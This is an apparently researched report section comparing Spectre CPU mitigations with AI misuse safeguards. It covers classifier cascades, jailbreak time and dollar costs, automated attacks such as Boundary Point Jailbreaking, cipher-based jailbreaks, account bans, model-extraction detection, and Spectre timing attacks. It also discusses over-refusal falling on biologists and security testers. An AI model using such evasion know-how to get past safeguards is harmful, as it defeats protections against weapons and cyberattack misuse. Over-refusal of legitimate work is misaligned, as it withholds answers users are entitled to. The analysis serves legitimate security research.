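Google DeepMind has built a similar cascade against requests for help with cyberattacks, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). It allows requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the ones in between to a language model. Cascades that sent fewer than one request in ten to the language model could make fewer errors than the language model alone. One that did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much to run, although the margins of error were wide. The research informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

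Long inputs caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because harmless text diluted the signal. Kramár and colleagues instead scored stretches of ten tokens and used the highest score, which reduced the misses to 3%. But with this method, longer texts have more chances to trigger a false alarm, and one probe that used the highest score wrongly flagged 82% of long, harmless prompts.

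The Google results also cast doubt on Anthropic's argument that an attacker can trick a model's output much more easily than its internal state. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests to hide their purpose, their chosen probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. However, their probe read only requests, and cybersecurity is especially hard to screen because attackers and defenders ask similar questions.

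According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's cascade for GPT-5 starts with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and only conversations that do go on to a second check that uses more compute. A topic is easier to recognise than a jailbreak, but the second check has to run on every harmless conversation about biology.

### Newer models

By mid-2026 Anthropic was using a probe and a language model to screen for cyberattacks as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports a test in which the model tried to write working attacks on known flaws in a browser component. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The model was not trying to evade the safeguards in these benchmark runs, so the result measures how well the classifiers recognise undisguised work on attacks.

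When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, most Anthropic products pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer rather than none. This is partly why a developer can tolerate more false alarms, and why Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

According to the system card, Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Expert testers have got past layered classifiers, at least partly, within hours or days.

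Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which followed in September, reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, attacked the updated safeguards for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and could not complete any of its intended attacks with Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that 10 consisted of smaller pieces of help, each of which its rules allow. Better recognition of forbidden content would not have blocked these 10, because no single piece was forbidden.

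### Selective protection and the problem of intent

A cascade saves computation in the same way as selective hardening on processors, by running its compute-intensive check only on the few exchanges that look suspicious. It also has the same weakness as Microsoft's selective compiler, because any risky case that the first search misses gets no further protection.

Processor defences depend on what an instruction can reach, so they apply equally to benign and malicious programs. A safeguard classifier, by contrast, often has to infer what a person intends to do with an answer. This lets it allow a student's ordinary chemistry question while blocking someone who wants a weapon. But attackers can manipulate the inference, because they choose the words it is based on.

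An unnecessary barrier makes a program slightly slower without changing its results, whereas an unnecessary refusal withholds an answer from someone who had a good reason to ask, while most other users notice nothing.

Some of these mistakes would remain even if the classifier understood every request perfectly. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send exactly the same request, and a classifier that sees only the words must treat them alike. The developer needs information from outside the conversation to tell them apart. Anthropic therefore offers the model behind Fable 5.1 in a second version, Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards for people and organisations it has vetted.

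## Slowing attackers down and measuring what an attack costs

When a safeguard blocks most attempts, an attacker has to keep trying. A Spectre attacker also has to repeat measurements, because reading one secret bit usually takes many. Defenders can therefore make attacks harder by making each attempt slower or less informative, or by making the attacker pay to try again.

### Coarser and noisier clocks

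In January 2018 browser makers reduced the precision of the clocks that web pages can read and switched off a shared-memory feature that let a page build its own clock. The V8 team showed that making a clock ten times coarser only multiplies the number of repetitions an attack needs by ten.

Random noise costs the attacker more. Suppose a fast read and a slow read differ by *d*, and each measurement has a random error of typical size *σ*. Errors partly cancel in an average, so the average of *n* measurements has a typical error of only *σ*/√*n*. To tell fast from slow about 98% of the time, the attacker needs this error to be no more than a quarter of *d*, which takes

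*n* = (4*σ* / *d*)²

measurements. Ten times as much noise therefore requires a hundred times as many. In the invented case below, *d* is 1 microsecond and the attacker makes 10,000 measurements a second.

| Typical error | Measurements per bit | Time per bit | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 1,600 | 0.16 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 100 microseconds | 160,000 | 16 seconds | 1 hour 8 minutes |
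| 1,000 microseconds | 16 million | 27 minutes | 4.7 days |

However noisy the clock is, *n* stays finite, so a patient attacker eventually gets the key. The attacker may also be able to increase the difference *d*. Making *d* ten times as large, without slowing the measurements, cuts the number needed to a hundredth, which cancels out a tenfold increase in noise.

### Frozen clocks at Cloudflare

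Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has a service called Workers that runs customers' programs on its own machines. Thousands of customers can share one machine, and many share a process. Giving each customer a separate process could take ten times as much processor time, according to Cloudflare's *Security model*, so the engineers instead made the clock advance only when a program communicates with the outside world. A program that reads the time, runs a loop a million times and reads the time again gets the same answer twice. Browsers could not adopt this rule, because existing web pages depend on a working clock. The rule also prevents honest developers from timing their own calculations, as Cloudflare's *Performance and timers* explains.

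An attacker can still time a program from outside by exchanging messages with it over the internet, but the measurements are much noisier. Cloudflare argues that this slows attacks enough to make other defences practical, an effect it calls "cascading slow-downs". If an attack takes hours, the company has time to notice unusual behaviour and move the program into its own process. The move slows an honest customer's program only a little, so Cloudflare can act on weak evidence. If an attack takes days, the company could restart the whole system daily, which moves everything in memory, so the attacker has to start searching again.

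The security document reports that Cloudflare, with help from leading Spectre experts, had not managed to build a remote attack that worked on the live service. Cloudflare's own researchers have since built one. Schwarzl and Pedersen reported in August 2026, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, that it leaked up to 12 bits a second with 99% accuracy. That is 360 times as fast as an earlier attack the company assessed in 2021, which leaked 120 bits an hour. At the new rate, an attacker who knows where to look could leak a 256-bit key in 21 seconds instead of over two hours. The team attacked only programs it controlled.

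Much of the improvement came from new ways to enlarge the timing difference (*d* in the formula). The monitoring system also failed to respond in time, because it moved a suspicious program only after its current run had ended, and some runs lasted for hours. Cloudflare has since changed the monitoring to handle long runs. It has also adopted a hardware feature that restricts access to other customers' memory within a shared process, though the researchers do not consider it a complete defence.

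The frozen clock still limits how much data an attacker can steal. At 12 bits a second, stealing a gigabyte would take about 21 years. But Cloudflare's estimate that any attack would need hours or weeks held only for the techniques known at the time.

### Hidden scores and query limits

People who search for jailbreaks learn from each failure, so developers can slow them down by revealing less. A thief opening a lock with six ten-digit wheels may need a million tries if he learns only whether the lock has opened. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, 60 tries are enough. A safeguard classifier's score would help an attacker in the same way, because the attacker could see whether a new attempt came closer than the last. A developer can withhold the score and reveal only whether the system blocked the request.

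Slowing attackers down makes their search for a working attack longer but does not prevent it. In 2026 a team that included the head of AISI's red team published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that works without any view of the target's inner workings. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran it against the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models. Between 92% and 100% of 25 forbidden biology requests got past the classifier, depending on the model.

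A query limit caps how many attempts an account can make in a given time. Red-teamers sent 198,000 queries to Anthropic's cascade that includes a probe and found one serious vulnerability. If the limit were 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 198 days to send that many, but 198 accounts could do it in a day. A query limit therefore slows attackers only if accounts are hard to get.

### Bans and identity checks

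Bans and identity checks both increase what an attacker spends on accounts. If a search triggers 100,000 blocked requests and the company bans each account after 50, the attacker uses up 2,000 accounts. At $1 each, these add $2,000 to the cost of the search. If an identity check raises the price of a usable false account to $50, they add $100,000 instead. The check may also leave evidence that helps the police catch the attacker.

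These numbers are invented, but attackers do obtain accounts in bulk. In 2026 Anthropic reported that people had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities by collecting answers to train their own model on. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested whether a company could detect such a campaign from the questions alone. Khilar added 50 cooperating accounts to records of real chatbot conversations. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns, but a monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks.

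When attackers mixed in ordinary questions to hide their campaigns, the best detector still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks. No detector caught a campaign built from real users' questions, chosen to favour useful subjects. However, campaigns that escaped every detector gave the copied model at most 42% of the improvement that an undisguised campaign gave.

Detection was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because the cooperating accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts observed. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that worked well enough to deploy. A company testing a model from ten accounts also looked just like a copier. The results may not apply to jailbreaks, because someone looking for a jailbreak sends many requests that a classifier will flag, while a copier can ask only harmless questions.

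Most public evidence on bans and identity checks describes what companies do rather than how well it works. OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. It also has a tiered access scheme called Daybreak for vetted users, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. Neither source estimates how much extra time or money an attacker would need as a result. OpenAI switched off some of its enforcement while AISI's experts tested for weaknesses, so the hours they needed may leave out time that an outsider would lose to bans.

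### How many hours a jailbreak takes

Those hours are still among the best public measurements of the effort a jailbreak takes. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. An expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave further comparisons in a talk. All the times are approximate.

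| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Company that made the model | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Subject, with the same model | 10 minutes (other harmful subjects) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The time it takes to break a model's defences varies sharply by subject, as well as over time. Companies have concentrated their defences on biology, so a model that withstands experts for hours on that subject may fail within minutes on another. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, suggests that this is why public reports seem to conflict. A company can truthfully call its model robust on the same day that users post embarrassing answers from it.

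The two times behind the 40-fold increase cover different kinds of work. The expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes by finding and applying an attack that was already public. Breaking the later system took 7 hours and required the expert to develop a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to break the later system.

More capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. AISI used results from a public competition to compare models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks. Test scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). Davies attributes the progress mainly to effort, such as separate classifiers and extra training. Capability can even help the attacker if the model can read a language or code that a weaker monitor cannot.

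Newer tests show that AISI's experts can still break leading models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026), an article from the New York Times, reported that the red team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The reporter also watched the team get forbidden instructions about a biological weapon from another system. When the model refused, a program sent it thousands of prompts until it complied.

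### How many dollars a jailbreak takes

Automation lets researchers state the cost of an attack in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked leading models with combinations of 67 known techniques. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 forbidden requests in one subject.

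| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, the chance of 1,000 random tries all failing would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 1,000 failures, the researchers could therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work. An attacker would then need more than 330 tries on average, which would cost over $14,000.

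The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology, even in the two weaker models, which fits AISI's finding that companies defend this subject best. For the other subjects, a more careful estimate put the cost at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That estimate accounted for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of checking that a jailbreak works reliably.

These figures cover only the fees for using the models. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because each requires a long search against the live system. An attacker using such a method might spend less than $14,000 to break the two stronger models, or far more.

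An attacker can also choose which model to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. If several models are capable enough for the attacker's purpose, the cost that matters is that of the cheapest one to jailbreak. Raising the cost of a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 from $14,000 to $140,000 would not stop someone who could get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58.

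### What a jailbreak does to the answers

A successful jailbreak may be less useful to the attacker if it makes the model's answers worse. The two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues measured cut Claude Opus 4's science score from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Guessing among the four possible answers would score about 25%. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91% on problems with known answers, and the losses were no smaller for more capable models. If that had remained true, attackers would have had to find a jailbreak and then accept worse help from the model.

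Zhu and colleagues tested newer models and reached the opposite conclusion, that more capable models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models on five science tests. They tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. One reason is that many jailbreaks put the request into a code, and the stronger models could decipher codes that the weaker ones could not.

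The loss was greater on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly tested knowledge. In an early experiment, a selection of the jailbreaks cut a model's performance by an average of 40% when it had to carry out a task instead of answering questions. Jailbreaks may therefore still impair long, multi-step projects more than the test scores suggest.

But the most effective attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, lowered Opus 4.6's scores by only 2%, and versions that were better at evading the classifier did not make the answers any worse. By contrast, elaborate codes that got past the classifier at least half the time reduced the model's performance by about a third. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on degraded answers when they argue that a model is safe. AISI's experience supports this advice, since its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate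 as those of a similar model without safeguards.

### Finding a jailbreak and sharing it

The main weakness of raising the cost of discovery is that only one person has to pay it. If finding a jailbreak costs *D*, using a copy costs *s*, and *N* people use it, the average cost per user is

*D* / *N* + *s*

The table leaves out *s*, which may be close to zero for text that people can copy and paste. The cost in the middle row is for seven hours of expert work at an invented rate of $200 an hour.

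| Cost of discovery | 1 user | 100 users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58 (Grok 4.5) | $58 | $0.58 | Under 1 cent |
| $1,400 (seven expert hours) | $1,400 | $14 | $0.14 |
| $14,200 (lower limit for the strongest models) | $14,200 | $142 | $1.42 |

If the strongest models were ten times as hard to break, 10,000 users splitting the cost of a jailbreak would still pay only $14.20 each. The finder may also be a hobbyist or researcher who means no harm and publishes the jailbreak for credit.

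Attackers who share a jailbreak risk the developer finding it too. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, since companies block the ones that circulate widely. If the developer blocks a $14,200 jailbreak after 100 people have used it, the cost is $142 per user, compared with $1.42 if 10,000 people had used it. Blocking jailbreaks quickly therefore raises the cost per user, even if it doesn't make them harder to discover.

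Blocking one text may not be enough, however. Timm and colleagues found that the idea behind a published jailbreak often works again in a new form. Automated attackers can also produce many versions at once. Zhu and colleagues got 135 from a single run of Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Nobody can withdraw or update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak for those copies works indefinitely.

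Spectre attacks are harder to share than jailbreaks. Anyone can copy the program, but each attacker still has to run it on the same machine as a particular victim and find the secret in that victim's memory. A chatbot's customers all use the same model, so a jailbreak that works for one will usually work for the rest.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Despite hundreds of research papers on Spectre, there is little sign that criminals use it. Schwarzl and Pedersen found no indication that anyone had exploited the weakness in Cloudflare's service over the previous three years. Intel likewise knew of no real attacks that used Branch Privilege Injection when researchers disclosed it. Neither statement rules out attacks, because a Spectre attack leaves no trace in ordinary log files, and a government agency that used one would have good reason to keep it secret.

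Criminals and terrorists misuse AI models. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which individuals used them to plan shootings and bombings, a terrorist group used them in combat and daily operations, and states used them in cyberattacks. Some of these people may not have needed a jailbreak, since AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests directly. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks, and says that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

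Part of the contrast may come from detection, because AI companies can review past requests, while the victim of a Spectre attack may never learn of it. The effort required probably explains much of the rest. A Spectre attack requires rare skills and a way to run code on the victim's machine, and it yields data at a few bits or kilobytes per second. Thieves can often steal a password more easily with a deceptive email. A jailbreak may take only an ordinary account and a prompt that someone else has written.

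### What delay buys

AISI values safeguards partly for what it calls an "adaptation buffer", though it does not expect them to prevent all misuse. The buffer is the time between when defenders learn of or foresee a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it in practice. During that time, governments can make rules, organisations can strengthen their defences and people can put the same capability to good use.

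Open-weight models limit this delay. In late 2025, AISI estimated that they were four to eight months behind the best closed models, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily remove its refusal training and switch off any classifiers around it. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January. Even if nobody jailbreaks it, an open model may have the same ability between May and September. The delay is even shorter if a rival company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards in March.

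The delay can also shrink without warning. Cloudflare expected Spectre attacks to be slow enough to give it time to prepare a defence, but new techniques cut the time needed to steal a key from hours to seconds. An automated jailbreaking method could similarly cut the time needed to get past safeguards that now delay experts for a working day.

The value of a few months' warning depends on the threat. Cloudflare installs V8 security updates in less than 24 hours, and Google has cut the equivalent delay for Chrome from 33 days to 15, so four to eight months would give both time to repair many of the flaws a new model could find. The same warning would be too short to develop most new vaccines, which usually takes years.

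## What legitimate users paid in speed and capability

Defences against Spectre also slow down legitimate users' programs. Engineers can measure most of this slowdown directly, because Linux lets them switch many of the defences off and run the same job again. *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022) reports such measurements on eight processors, and Behrens's doctoral thesis describes the work at greater length.

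### Eight processors with the defences on and off

Five of the processors came from Intel and three from AMD, and they ranged from a two-core laptop chip to a 32-core server chip. The researchers compared each machine only with itself, because a newer chip may be faster for reasons unrelated to security. They ran Linux with its default defences, then switched these off one after another and attributed each change in speed to the defence they had just removed. They controlled Firefox's own defences through the browser's settings.

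Two runs of the same test could differ by a couple of percent, as much as some of the effects the researchers wanted to measure. So they repeated each test until the 95% confidence interval, the margin of error around the average, was narrow enough.

The tests cross different security boundaries. LEBench, which makes constant requests to the operating system, ran more than 30% slower with the defences on older Intel chips and less than 3% slower on the newest. AMD's chips had small slowdowns from the start because they were never vulnerable to some of the attacks. Scores on Octane 2, a test of JavaScript in Firefox, fell 15% to 25% on both old and new chips.

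Other work barely slowed down. Programs that mostly calculate and rarely call the operating system usually ran within 0.5% of their undefended speed and never differed by more than 2%. When the researchers ran LEBench inside a virtual machine and changed only the host's defences, the results changed by no more than 3% in either direction. The measurements varied too much to show whether there was a real slowdown.

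### Why the tax falls on crossings

Most of these defences do extra work each time the processor moves from one security domain to another, for example from a program to the operating system. Behrens timed the steps separately and found that on Broadwell, the oldest chip in the study, entering the operating system takes 49 clock cycles and leaving it takes 40. Page-table isolation, the defence against Meltdown, adds 206 cycles in each direction. Clearing small internal buffers on the way out, to stop a later family of attacks that leak whatever data are passing through them, adds another 610. Together, these two defences lengthen the round trip from 89 cycles to 1,111.

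At Broadwell's 2.4 billion cycles a second, the extra 1,022 cycles take 0.43 microseconds. A program that normally calls the operating system 1,000 times a second would take about 0.04% longer, one that makes 100,000 calls a second would take 4.3% longer, and one that makes a million would take 43% longer. LEBench makes millions of calls a second. A virtual machine reading and writing a simulated disk switched to its host only tens of thousands of times a second, which Behrens thinks is why that test showed no clear slowdown.

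Newer Intel chips are not vulnerable to Meltdown or the buffer attacks, so Linux leaves out the two steps that defend against them. On the newest Intel server chip in the study, the round trip takes 77 cycles. The overhead fell because newer chips no longer needed the slowest defences. With one partial exception, the defences did not become much faster.

The remaining slowdown on LEBench came almost entirely from defences against Spectre variant 2. Intel's newer hardware defence adds a small, irregular delay to entering the operating system. An entry usually takes about 70 cycles, but one in every 8 to 20 takes 210 more, which adds an average of 10 to 26 cycles per entry. Behrens could not fully explain the pattern.

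This method cannot detect speed that a chip maker permanently gave up in the hardware, because no setting restores it. The slowdown that fell from over 30% to under 3% therefore includes only the effect of defences that a user can turn off.

Part of the slowdown on older chips also came from the design of operating systems. Behrens built an experimental operating system, WARD, that can handle many of a program's requests while only that program's data are mapped into memory. WARD can skip the slow protective steps for those requests because no one else's secrets are exposed. A common programming command that lists a project's changed files took 11.2% longer with WARD's defences and 24.6% longer with the standard ones. But WARD grew out of a small research system, and some of its changes affect the entire kernel, so doing the same to Linux would take a lot of work.

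### Why browsers kept paying

Firefox translates a web page's JavaScript into machine code and runs it in the same program as data that the page must not see. To stop the bounds-check attack, Firefox adds an instruction before each list access to replace any out-of-range position with zero. The instruction is quick, but it makes the processor wait until the list's length is available. Over the many millions of accesses in Octane 2, a JavaScript benchmark, this lowered the score by about 4%. A similar check on object types lowered it by about 6%.

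The defences against this first Spectre variant caused around half of the browser's slowdown. The operating system's own defences against the same variant had no measurable effect on LEBench, because its programmers had protected selected places in the code by hand. No fast commercial processor had a hardware defence that would let Firefox drop the extra instructions.

The figure of 15% to 25% probably overstates the later slowdown for Firefox users. Some of it came from a defence against Speculative Store Bypass that Linux stopped enabling for Firefox by default in January 2022. Chrome had already dropped its compiler defences in favour of Site Isolation.

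Researchers are still finding attacks on this part of the browser. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that VUSec disclosed one called Branch Target Reuse in September. It targets the compilers that browsers use to translate JavaScript while a page runs, so browser makers are unlikely to be able to remove their defences soon.

### Randal's objection

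Randal argues that papers claiming to evaluate the slowdown from mitigating Spectre often measure only a small set of defences that cannot stop all the variants, and names the study by Behrens and colleagues as an example. Published slowdowns for programs that use one of the software defences throughout range from 36% to 440%, and even those defences each cover only some kinds of wrong guess by the processor.

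The thesis supports the factual part of this. Its list of Linux's default settings marks two protections that were switched off on processors in the study that needed them against known attacks. The "under 3%" figure is therefore not the full slowdown required to be safe from Spectre.

Behrens and colleagues' results are still a good measure of how much speed Linux users lost to the protections they had, even if those protections were incomplete. Randal asks how much speed users would lose with full protection.

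The two sets of numbers also apply to different amounts of code. Suppose a program spends a fraction *k* of its time in the operating system, and complete protection makes the operating system's code take *s* times as long. The whole job then takes longer by

*k* × (*s* − 1)

How much a defence slows a program depends on how much of its time the program spends in the protected code. If protection makes that code three times as slow, a program that spends 2% of its time there takes 4% longer, and one that spends half its time there takes twice as long.

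Davoli, Avanzini and Rezk (2024) proved in *Comprehensive Kernel Safety in the Spectre Era* that certain changes to a kernel's code would protect it against attackers who exploit speculation, provided the kernel is already safe against ordinary attacks. One version blocks every kind of speculation in their model while the kernel is running. They measured low overheads on programs that calculate heavily, which they attribute to computers spending most of their time outside the kernel. Thorough protection of one component can therefore be possible without slowing programs much. These kernel changes would not protect a browser, though, because the browser code at risk is the same code that does the browser's work.

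Randal's survey gives another reason to distrust low slowdown figures. The designers of SpecTerminator, a protected processor, reported a 6% slowdown. An independent evaluation measured 25% and found that one of the protections was not working as intended. Another design's reported slowdown of 14.5% rose to as much as 63.4% when a different team measured it and extended its protection to more of the processor's data.

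### Processors since 2024

In 2022 Behrens was optimistic because the defences that still slowed new chips all dealt with attacks from 2018, and attacks discovered since had added little to the slowdown. The repair for Retbleed then slowed some machines by up to 28%. Klotz reports in *Zen 5 CPU performance is unaffected by Inception mitigation* that the repair for Inception, a 2023 attack, could cut the performance of AMD's Zen 3 chips by up to 54% on specific workloads.

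AMD's Zen 5, released in 2024, is immune to Inception, and Klotz describes the penalty from its remaining defences as virtually nil. He bases that judgement on tests by the Linux hardware reviewer Michael Larabel, which mostly support it. In Larabel's *AMD Zen 5 Mitigations*, car-crash simulations, software compilation and file compression took almost exactly as long with the defences on as off. A test in which programs repeatedly pass messages to each other took 2% to 5% longer. But in one artificial test that repeatedly makes the operating system copy files, the machine completed 21.5% fewer operations a second.

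Some jobs ran faster with the defences on, including all eight versions of one database test, which gained between 2% and 15%. This could be noise, but Phoronix's *Disabling Spectre V2 Mitigations Is What Can Impair AMD Ryzen 7000 Series* reports the same for most tests on the previous generation of processors. Such speedups can have ordinary causes. Behrens mentions a flaw that Linux developers closed by always saving certain registers when switching between programs, instead of waiting until it was necessary. On modern processors, always saving them was faster for some work.

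Intel's recent chips show a similar improvement. Phoronix's *Intel CPU Security Mitigation Costs From Haswell Through Panther Lake* compares laptop chips from several generations, and the newer ones lose much less speed to the mitigations, according to a summary on daily.dev. Panther Lake, the newest tested, no longer needs defences against Meltdown or Retbleed but still needs them against the first two Spectre variants.

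A chip can also become slower after someone has bought it. Phoronix's *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake* describes an Intel laptop chip that performed worse with up-to-date Linux software than it had in December 2023. Follow-up tests found that a defence against Branch History Injection, added after the launch, measurably slowed a number of workloads. The buyers had chosen the chip based on tests run without that defence.

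Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, reports that Ubuntu, a version of Linux, gained 20% in performance by removing some protections from Intel's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The kernel already had its own protections, and Ubuntu's and Intel's security teams agreed that the extra ones did too little to justify the slowdown. Schneier agrees, because Spectre and Meltdown attacks are hard to carry out and there are easier ways into most systems.

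### What AI safeguards take from their users

A slow processor still gives the right answer. An AI safeguard can also slow its users down and cost them money, but their larger loss is usually in capability, such as an answer they don't get or a task the model no longer completes.

Cascades have made the amount of extra computation small, and they need not add much delay for most users, who never trigger the slower second check. Any extra wait affects particular users, such as those who ask OpenAI's GPT-5 about biology.

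False refusals also fall unevenly across users. The 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's cascade, which may include some deserved refusals, is an average that includes people asking for recipes or spreadsheet help, so the rate for biologists is probably higher. In tests, the retrained biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 flagged about 85% fewer requests than before, but it could still have flagged up to 15% of the test requests. A weaker model would usually answer the flagged requests.

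Security professionals are harder to tell apart from attackers, because their work can be identical. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems before a criminal does. Fable 5's safeguards flagged nearly every test run in which the model tried to write working attacks. That helps against criminals, but the safeguards would presumably stop penetration testers who asked for the same work just as often.

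Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users by checking who they are, as Anthropic does when it gives vetted organisations a model version with looser safeguards. Users then have to apply and wait, which is probably easier for a hospital or a large security company than for a student or a freelance researcher.

### What training and isolation do to ability

A classifier does not change the model, so the answers it lets through are as good as they would have been without it. Safety training changes the weights that produce every answer, which can make the model worse at tasks unrelated to safety.

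This loss is hard for an outsider to measure. Behrens could run the same chip with a defence on and off, but a chatbot's customers cannot turn off refusal training, because it is already in the model's weights. Testing whether it has weakened the model's reasoning requires two models that differ only in that training. The developer can make such a pair, and other researchers can make one from an open-weight model. Comparing products from different companies, or releases from the same company, does not isolate the effect.

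The clearest comparison of this kind comes from image classifiers, whose ordinary accuracy fell by 7.9 points with adversarial training in 2018, and by much less in later models. With language models, the effect depends on the method. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking made models worse at using passages about the forbidden subject, while filtering the training data did not visibly harm other abilities. With either method, a biologist who needs the missing knowledge still loses it.

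The largest measured losses come from isolation in AI agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, completed 70% of tasks without CaMeL and 40% with it. Isolation affects anyone whose task depends on something the agent has not read yet, and most of those people have never asked about a pathogen or a software flaw.

### Percentages of different things

| Defence and work | Cost | Percentage of what | Who bears it |
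|---|---|---|---|
| Linux defaults, requests to the operating system | Over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the newest | Performance of the same machine with the defences off | Users of programs that call the operating system constantly |
| Linux and Firefox defaults, JavaScript | 15–25% | Benchmark score with the defences off | Users of demanding web pages |
| Linux defaults, calculation in one program | Usually within 0.5% | Running time with the defences off | Hardly anyone |
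| Linux defaults on Zen 5, copying files | 21.5% | Operations per second with the defences off | Users of a few unusual programs |
| Anthropic's first deployable classifiers | 23.7% | Cost of running the model | The company, and customers if it raises prices |
| Anthropic's cascade with a probe | 0.05% | All requests in a month of traffic | Mostly people whose requests resemble misuse |
| Adversarial training of an image classifier, 2018 | 7.9 points | All unaltered test photographs | Everyone who uses the classifier |
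| CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 points | All the test tasks | Users whose tasks need planning along the way |

Comparing the percentages doesn't show whether a slowdown or a refusal rate is worse for users. A 3% slowdown adds 18 seconds to a ten-minute job. A 0.05% refusal rate affects only one request in 2,000, but the person who made that request may get nothing.

The percentage given for a loss also depends on the baseline. CaMeL's loss of 30 points is 30% of all the tasks in the test, but 43% of the tasks the model could do without CaMeL. Ubuntu's 20% gain is relative to the protected speed. Measured from the unprotected speed, as in Behrens's tests, the same difference would be a loss of about 17%.

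### Why the average hides the tax

A chatbot's published average rate of wrongful refusals doesn't show whether they are concentrated in one group of users. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests and wrongly refuses 500 of them, or 0.05%. If the refusals fell at random, someone who sends 20 requests a day would be refused about once every 100 days and might never think about it. But if biologists sent 10,000 of the requests and received all 500 refusals, their refusal rate would be 5%, and a biologist who sends 20 requests a day would be refused about once a day.

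More generally, if the average refusal rate is *r*, and a group sends a share *w* of the requests and receives a share *h* of the refusals, the group's own rate is

*r* × *h* / *w*

In the example this is 0.05% × 1 / 0.01, or 5%. The smaller the group, the higher its rate can be without visibly changing the average.

Wrongful refusals are more disruptive in long tasks. If a biologist's project takes 50 requests and each has an independent 5% chance of being refused, the chance that none is refused is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Sharma and colleagues used the same kind of arithmetic to argue that an imperfect safeguard can still defeat an attacker who needs many steps. Most legitimate researchers, though, can rephrase a refused question or ask a colleague.

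Processor averages can hide large individual slowdowns in the same way. If 99 programs lose nothing and one loses 21.5%, the average loss is about 0.2%, which a reviewer can fairly describe as virtually nil. The owner of the slow program can simply buy a faster machine or more machines, but a company whose security staff keep having requests refused cannot fix this by paying for more requests.

### Whether AI costs are falling

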